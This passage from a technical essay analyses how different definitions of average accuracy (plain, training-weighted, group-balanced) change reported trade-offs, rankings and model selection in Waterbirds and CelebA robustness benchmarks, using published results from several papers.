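The overlap here is large enough that these two averages would have a correlation of 0.78 even if majority and minority accuracy were unrelated and equally variable. The curve is much easier to see in their plots of the separate accuracies.

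The paper's Waterbirds results don't transfer directly to the usual worst-group plot because they use a modified dataset and different group definitions. In this version, 80% of the images of each kind of bird have a matching background. The "majority" is every image with a water background and the "minority" is every image with a land background, so each contains both matching and mismatched images, and neither axis shows the accuracy of a single group.

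This grouping may also produce some of the curve. A model that starts predicting "waterbird" more often will usually gain accuracy on water backgrounds, where waterbirds are relatively common, and lose accuracy on land backgrounds. In the theoretical analysis, the difference in accuracy between the two backgrounds is proportional to the difference in accuracy between the two classes. The analysis assumes that the background has no effect on the image once the class is known, which can't be true of Waterbirds, but a shift in the models' cutoff for predicting "waterbird" could still contribute to the curve.

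*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make in-distribution and shifted accuracy negatively correlated, and that this can also happen with spurious features. Waterbirds has both a strong spurious feature and some wrong labels. A downward trend in a plot that uses training weights for the average might therefore reflect a real conflict between these accuracies, and changing the average wouldn't remove it.

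### SubpopBench's two lines

Yang and colleagues plot worst-group accuracy against several other metrics for their SubpopBench models. They find that worst-group accuracy rises linearly with "adjusted accuracy", their name for the group-balanced average, and present this as consistent with earlier accuracy-on-the-line results. But the group-balanced average isn't in-distribution accuracy, and on a dataset with four groups it gives the worst group a quarter of the weight.

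Arithmetic limits contribute to the upward trend in such a plot. Worst-group accuracy can't exceed the average, and with four groups it can't be below $4A-300$, where $A$ is the group-balanced average in percent. The worst group can therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80% when this average is 80%, from 60% to 90% when it is 90%, and from 80% to 95% when it is 95%. Because the range narrows, models must converge towards the top right corner as they improve. Plain accuracy restricts worst-group accuracy much less. At a plain accuracy of 95%, the worst group can be as low as 55% on Waterbirds and 0% on CelebA.

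The printed results are enough to redraw part of the CelebA plot. Worst-group accuracy rises by 26.4 points from ERM to group DRO. The slope of the line between the two methods is +4.6 with the group-balanced average, −7.1 with plain accuracy and about −7.5 with estimated training weights. With the class-balanced average, the line is almost vertical. The direction also reverses for the nine other methods whose worst-group accuracy is above 80%. On Waterbirds, the slope from ERM to group DRO is about +2 with both plain accuracy and the group-balanced average. It was −7.9 in the 2019 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, which used training weights.

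Readers may not be able to tell from the axis label which average is plotted. *ViG-Bias* (2024), which presents a method for finding and reducing image biases, reports an "adjusted average accuracy" that weights the groups by their training counts. If accuracy improved only on waterbirds on land, the points would move along a line with a slope of 86 against this measure and 4 against SubpopBench's "adjusted accuracy".

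Yang and colleagues also found that worst-case precision, the lowest precision of any class, falls along a line as worst-group accuracy rises, which they call an "intrinsic tradeoff". Precision depends on how common each class is, so the size of this trade-off also depends on the test mixture. On CelebA, the precision of "blond" answers was about 15 points lower under group DRO than under ERM. If the test set had equal numbers of blond and non-blond portraits and accuracy on each class stayed the same, the gap would be about 4 points, so most of it comes from the large share of non-blond people in the test set.

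### Other published points

Some papers print enough pairs of average and worst-group accuracy to draw a small plot. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* (2023) gives "worst and mean" group accuracy for ERM on six versions of Waterbirds, with different shares of matching backgrounds:

| Matching backgrounds (%) | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Slope from the row above |
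|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 93.13 | 84.42 | |
| 80 | 90.97 | 83.42 | 0.5 |
| 90 | 88.06 | 76.36 | 2.4 |
| 95 | 85.57 | 71.31 | 2.0 |
| 99 | 75.73 | 48.74 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 66.83 | 30.33 | 2.1 |

The wording suggests a group-balanced average, though plain accuracy would also fit. The average is very unlikely to be training-weighted, because the ERM network in *Just Train Twice* has a similar worst-group accuracy and a training-weighted average of 97.3%.

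After the first step, the points lie close to a line with a slope of about 2. We'd expect this slope if both minority groups lost accuracy together and the majority groups stayed the same, because the minority groups have half the weight in either average. With the standard training weights, the same changes would give a slope of 20. If each row used its own training proportions, the trend might reverse. In the last row, mismatched images would have no weight, so a network with 30% accuracy on its worst group could still have a very high average.

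In the same table, DFR's mean accuracy stays between 91.2% and 91.3% as the share of matching backgrounds rises from 90% to 99% and then 100%, but its worst-group accuracy falls from 88.4% to 83.8% and then 83.3%.

More recent figures come from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), which compares methods on the standard Waterbirds and on a version where every training background matches:

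| Method | Standard, average | Standard, worst group | All matching, average | All matching, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 90.7 | 64.9 | 74.8 | 46.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 90.7 | 73.1 | 79.0 | 58.0 |
| LfF | 91.9 | 79.1 | 80.6 | 61.5 |

The average is probably plain accuracy, because the other two definitions would require unlikely results from ERM, which scores 90.7% on the standard dataset. If that figure were group-balanced, ERM would have to average 99.3% on the three groups other than its worst. If it were training-weighted, ERM would have to misclassify about 8% of the matching images.

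On the standard dataset, the line from ERM to CVaR DRO is vertical, and the line from ERM to LfF has a slope of about 12. On the other version, the slopes are 2.8 and 2.6. The steep slopes are unreliable because the average accuracies on the standard dataset differ by at most 1.2 points, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0. When models barely differ in average accuracy, small random changes can make the slope very large or reverse its sign.

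Hill and colleagues' 2025 experiments have the same problem. They retrained the last layer of ERM networks on data in which the ratio of minority to majority images ranged from 0.05 to 1. Worst-group accuracy often changed substantially while average accuracy stayed nearly constant, so plotting worst-group against average accuracy would give an almost vertical band. On CelebA, we'd expect this whether the average uses training weights or is plain accuracy. On Waterbirds, the interpretation depends on which average they used, and they don't define it. A training-weighted average could stay constant while accuracy rose a lot on the minority groups and barely fell elsewhere, whereas constant plain accuracy would mean that losses elsewhere had cancelled those gains.

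They also report how strongly the retrained networks' accuracy correlated with ERM's as the group ratio in ERM's training data changed. On CelebA, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.93 for worst-group accuracy and from −0.71 to 0.46 for average accuracy, depending on the ratio used for retraining. Each correlation is based on only five group ratios, and average accuracy hardly changes, so much of the range for average accuracy may be noise.

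## Which method or model comes out ahead

Readers often rank methods by average accuracy, and the order can depend on how that average is weighted. Liu and colleagues compared five methods on Waterbirds. Their averages for ERM and group DRO are training-weighted, and those for CVaR DRO and JTT probably are too, because they come from the same code base. They ran LfF with code from Nam and colleagues, so training weights are only an assumption for that method. The table below gives the exact plain accuracy for ERM, because they report all four of its group accuracies. For the other methods, it gives the range of plain accuracies consistent with the reported average and worst-group accuracy.

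| Method | Average (training-weighted) | Worst group | Plain accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 97.3 | 72.6 | 85.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 96.0 | 75.9 | 86.5 to 95.5 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.5 to 96.6 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | 90.1 to 96.5 |
| LfF | 91.2 | 78.0 | 84.9 to 95.5 |

ERM has the highest average accuracy when the groups are weighted by their share of the training data. By plain accuracy, it falls behind CVaR DRO, group DRO and JTT no matter how their mistakes are distributed across the groups, and it may rank last of the five methods. The other four can't be ranked because their ranges of possible accuracy overlap too much.

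### Classifying with and without the background

An experiment in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar effect for one network given different inputs. The paper's classifier, SEG-MIL-CBM, is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts an image's class from its scores on human-readable concepts. It first cuts the image into segments and scores each one separately.

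They took 1,000 random Waterbirds test images and made two altered copies of each. One copy kept only the pixels inside the segments and filled the rest with the image's mean colour. The other kept only the pixels outside the segments. They tested the trained network on all three versions without changing its parameters.

They print all four group accuracies but label the groups only G0 to G3. Group sizes of 382, 393, 113 and 112 reproduce every printed percentage, so G0 and G1, the two larger groups, must be the landbirds. The background-only results show which groups have backgrounds that match the bird type. The last two rows below are calculated.

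| | Whole image | Segments only | Background only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 97.6 | 88.7 | 90.6 |
| Landbirds on water | 70.5 | 78.1 | 30.3 |
| Waterbirds on land | 77.0 | 84.1 | 34.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 98.2 | 89.3 | 97.3 |
| *Plain accuracy (reported)* | *84.7* | *84.1* | *61.3* |
| *Training-weighted average* | *96.5* | *88.4* | *89.1* |
| *Group-balanced average* | *85.8* | *85.1* | *63.2* |

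By plain accuracy, the segments are far more useful to the network than the background, leading by almost 23 points. With training weights, the background leads by 0.7 points. The standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points if the two sets of mistakes are independent, so the two inputs are effectively tied. Chance can't explain why the much larger gap in plain accuracy disappears with training weights.

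The choice of average also changes the measured effect of removing the background. The training-weighted average falls by 8.1 points, and the error rate more than triples, from 3.5% to 11.6%, so the network relied heavily on the background for images like those in the training set. Plain accuracy hides this reliance, falling by only 0.6 points, because the mistakes that the background prevents on matching images nearly cancel the ones it causes on mismatched images.

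The two altered inputs would swap ranks if the share of matching backgrounds crossed about 94% and the group accuracies stayed the same. The share in the training set is 95%.

Eisenberg and colleagues wanted to know whether the network could classify images from the background alone. Plain accuracy suits that purpose better than the training-weighted average, which is higher for classifiers that use the background. The group-balanced average is better still, because a rule that uses only the background should score about 50% on it. The network scored 63.2% on background-only images, with a standard error of about 1.4 points, so those images probably still contained some information about the bird. The filled-in area may have revealed the bird's outline, or the segments may have missed parts of the bird.

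They call the test a diagnostic and not a replacement benchmark, because the segments come from the model's own preprocessing. The segments may also include some background, which would help explain why the network still does better on matching images when given only the segments.

### Average columns copied from other papers

Many papers copy some of their comparison figures from earlier papers, so the averages in a single column may follow different definitions.

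The main Waterbirds table in the same paper has this problem. Eisenberg and colleagues define average accuracy as performance "across all test samples", which is plain accuracy. But their ERM row, with an average of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, matches the figures Sagawa and colleagues published for ordinary settings, where the average uses training weights. SEG-MIL-CBM has an average of 85.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.0%, so it seems to lose almost 12 points of average accuracy compared with ERM.

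Most of that loss comes from mixing definitions. The paper gives group accuracies for three runs of a close variant, with a plain accuracy of 85.4% and a worst-group accuracy of 72.2%. The printed averages match plain accuracy to two decimals if the paper lists the waterbird groups first. Weighted by training proportions, the same runs average about 96.6%, less than a point below ERM's 97.3%.

The definition of average accuracy also affects the discussion of the results. Eisenberg and colleagues present their method as giving up some accuracy for predictions that people can inspect. Its worst-group accuracy is indeed much lower than that of methods such as group DRO. But a reader comparing the averages would conclude that making predictions inspectable greatly reduces accuracy even compared with ordinary training, and the group accuracies don't support that.

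Copied rows can be hard to trace. Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, present a method called GSR, which learns how much weight each of a set of held-out training images should have when retraining a network's last layer. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a small change in one image's weight would affect the loss on other images. Their appendix lists average accuracies for GSR and its competitors. Three of the Waterbirds rows match earlier papers exactly:

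| Row | Average | Worst group | Matching source | Definition of the average |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | Sagawa and colleagues | Training-weighted, stated in an appendix |
| JTT | 93.3 | 86.7 | Liu and colleagues | Training-weighted, inferred from the ERM group accuracies |
| MAPLE | 92.9 | 91.7 | Zhou and colleagues | Not established |

*Model Agnostic Sample Reweighting for Out-of-Distribution Learning* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces MAPLE, which also learns a weight for each training image but retrains the whole network. The paper's Waterbirds table has the same figures for ERM, CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT as Liu and colleagues' table. MAPLE's own average, 92.9%, may use the same definition as those figures, but the numbers don't confirm this. If it is plain accuracy, the training-weighted average could be anywhere from 91.8% to 94.1%, so MAPLE could rank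 above group DRO or remain below JTT.

Qiao and colleagues write that mean accuracy estimates performance "when there is no distribution shift". On Waterbirds, that describes the training-weighted average, and their own ERM result is consistent with that. The mean accuracy column may well use this average throughout, but a reader has to check three other papers to see whether it does, and still can't be sure about MAPLE.

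Some numbers also changed when later papers copied them. For LfF on CelebA, Liu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 85.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 77.2%, while Zhou and colleagues give 86.0% and 70.6%. The second pair might come from an earlier version of the paper.

Comparisons with general-purpose models also depend on which average accuracy is used. Roder and Schweighofer report a plain accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds for CLIP, which they did not train on the dataset. This is 37 points below the 97.3% often quoted for ERM, but only 24 points below ERM's plain accuracy in SubpopBench and 34 below ERM's in their own experiments.

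### A test for unlabelled averages

Worst-group accuracy can sometimes show that an average is not what it seems. Let $m$ be the worst-group accuracy in percent and $w_{\text{small}}$ the smallest of the four group weights. The average is highest when the worst group has the smallest weight and the classifier is perfect on the other three, so

$$A_w\;\le\;100-w_{\text{small}}\,(100-m).$$

For plain accuracy on Waterbirds, $w_{\text{small}}$ is 0.111. Here is the test on five published pairs:

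| Result | Average | Worst group | Limit for plain accuracy | Can it be plain accuracy? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| ERM, Sagawa and colleagues | 97.0 | 63.7 | 96.0 | No |
| ERM, Liu and colleagues | 97.3 | 72.6 | 97.0 | No |
| ERM, Qiao and colleagues | 98.1 | 74.9 | 97.2 | No |
| GSR without the Hessian | 97.7 | 87.5 | 98.6 | Possibly |
| MAPLE | 92.9 | 91.7 | 99.1 | Possibly |

The test also works for figures averaged over several training runs, because the limit holds in each run and is linear in $m$. Both figures must come from the same networks. The limit does not apply if the best average accuracy comes from one checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training) and the best worst-group accuracy comes from another.

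The test mostly flags averages from ERM, and it reveals less about the averages of more robust classifiers. A training-weighted average of 97.3% exceeds the limit only if worst-group accuracy is below about 75.6%. For an average of 93.5%, which is typical of robust methods, worst-group accuracy would have to be below about 41%.

On CelebA, the test can't distinguish plain accuracy from the training-weighted average, because blond men have about 0.9% of the weight in both.

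Passing the test doesn't show that an average is plain accuracy. A second calculation can help by checking whether a low average could be training-weighted. The two minority groups have 5% of the training weight and an accuracy of at least $m$, so accuracy on images with matching backgrounds can't exceed

$$\frac{A-0.05\,m}{0.95}.$$

If SEG-MIL-CBM's average of 85.7% were training-weighted, its accuracy on matching images would be at most 86.5%. The variant's accuracy on these images is about 98%, so the average is almost certainly plain. This check depends on which error rates are plausible, and it doesn't settle the question for MAPLE. If MAPLE's average were training-weighted, it would have to misclassify at least 7% of matching images, which is plausible because group DRO, whose average is known to be training-weighted, must misclassify at least 6%.

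Sometimes knowing how the averages were defined doesn't settle which method has the higher plain accuracy. If both averages are training-weighted, GSR without the Hessian, a simplified version that leaves out the curvature of the loss, beats full GSR on that measure by 97.7% to 94.9%, although its worst-group accuracy is 5.4 points lower. Its plain accuracy could then be anywhere from 92.9% to 97.5%, compared with 93.9% to 97.3% for the full method. Only the group accuracies would show which is higher.

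### Choosing checkpoints and settings by average accuracy

The definition of average accuracy can also affect which networks appear in a results table. Researchers train a method with many settings, save checkpoints during training, and keep the network with the best score on the validation images. If that score is an average, the weight it gives each group affects which network they keep.

Suppose A and B, the two invented classifiers from the discussion of robust training, are checkpoints from a single training run, and each has the same group accuracies on the validation images as it had there. A researcher who chose by training-weighted average would keep A, which relies heavily on the background, because it scores 97.4% and B scores 93.4%. If they chose by plain accuracy, they would keep B, which scores 92.7% to A's 85.6%. Plain accuracy favours B only because half of the official validation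 images have mismatched backgrounds. Someone who set aside a random part of the training images for validation instead would get nearly the training-weighted result and keep A.

Plain accuracy is also a less noisy criterion than worst-group accuracy. For A, its standard error is about one point on the 1,199 validation images, compared with 4.2 points for accuracy on the 133 waterbirds on land.

The drop in JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA, mentioned earlier, comes from a larger experiment. Liu and colleagues tuned three methods twice, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy on the validation images. None of the three uses group labels for the training images. The resulting worst-group accuracies on the test set were:

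| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

Tuning for the average lowered worst-group accuracy by a mean of 24 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA. CelebA also had the larger loss in SubpopBench. When tuned for the average, all three methods did worse than ERM tuned for the worst group, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The selection rule therefore mattered more than the choice between ERM and a robust method. Liu and colleagues explain that tuning for the average typically led to weaker penalties on large network parameters and longer training.

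Choosing by worst-group accuracy requires group labels for validation images, but perhaps not for many of them. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for worst-group accuracy on a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, or 119 images, its worst-group test accuracy was 86.9%, about the same as with the full set. With a twentieth, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the validation set was enough to reach 82.2%, even though a sample of that size would contain only about nine blond men. These results are a little surprising, because accuracy on so few images is noisy. They may depend on JTT having few settings to choose from and on which images were sampled.

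Some methods use the validation images for more than selecting a model. Qiao and colleagues split the validation set in half, using one half to learn the weights of the training images and the other to select the model. They warn that using the same images for both easily leads to overfitting. On Waterbirds, the split leaves only about 66 waterbirds on land in each half.

MAPLE adjusts its training weights to reduce the loss on the fifth of the validation images with the highest loss. In the official Waterbirds split, mismatched images make up 5% of the training set and half of the validation set, although Zhou and colleagues say that training and validation data come from the same distribution in tasks of this kind. The highest-loss fifth could therefore consist entirely of mismatched images. If only 5% of the validation images were mismatched, as in the training set, they could make up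 at most a quarter of that fifth.

If Zhou and colleagues used the official Waterbirds validation set, its balanced backgrounds gave MAPLE information about the minority groups without any group labels. This may have contributed to its worst-group accuracy of 91.7%. The balance can't fully explain MAPLE's success, because MAPLE also reached 88.0% on CelebA, where the validation set is about as skewed as the training set.

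### Rankings by worst-group accuracy

Once the networks are fixed, their ranking by worst-group accuracy is the same under all of these weights. In the experiment with altered images, the network's worst-group accuracy is 78.1% with segments only, 70.5% with whole images and 30.3% with backgrounds only. The five methods that Liu and colleagues compared also keep the same order, with group DRO first and ERM last.

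Small differences in worst-group accuracy still mean little. Zhou and colleagues say MAPLE outperforms group DRO by 0.3 points on Waterbirds, but an accuracy of about 91.5% on a group of 642 test images has a standard error of 1.1 points.

Copying can also cause problems with worst-group accuracy, because different teams train and tune the networks they call "ERM" differently. Eisenberg and colleagues list ERM at 60.0%, 12 points below SEG-MIL-CBM's 72.0%. But Liu and colleagues report 72.6% for their ERM network and Qiao and colleagues report 74.9%, both slightly above SEG-MIL-CBM's result.
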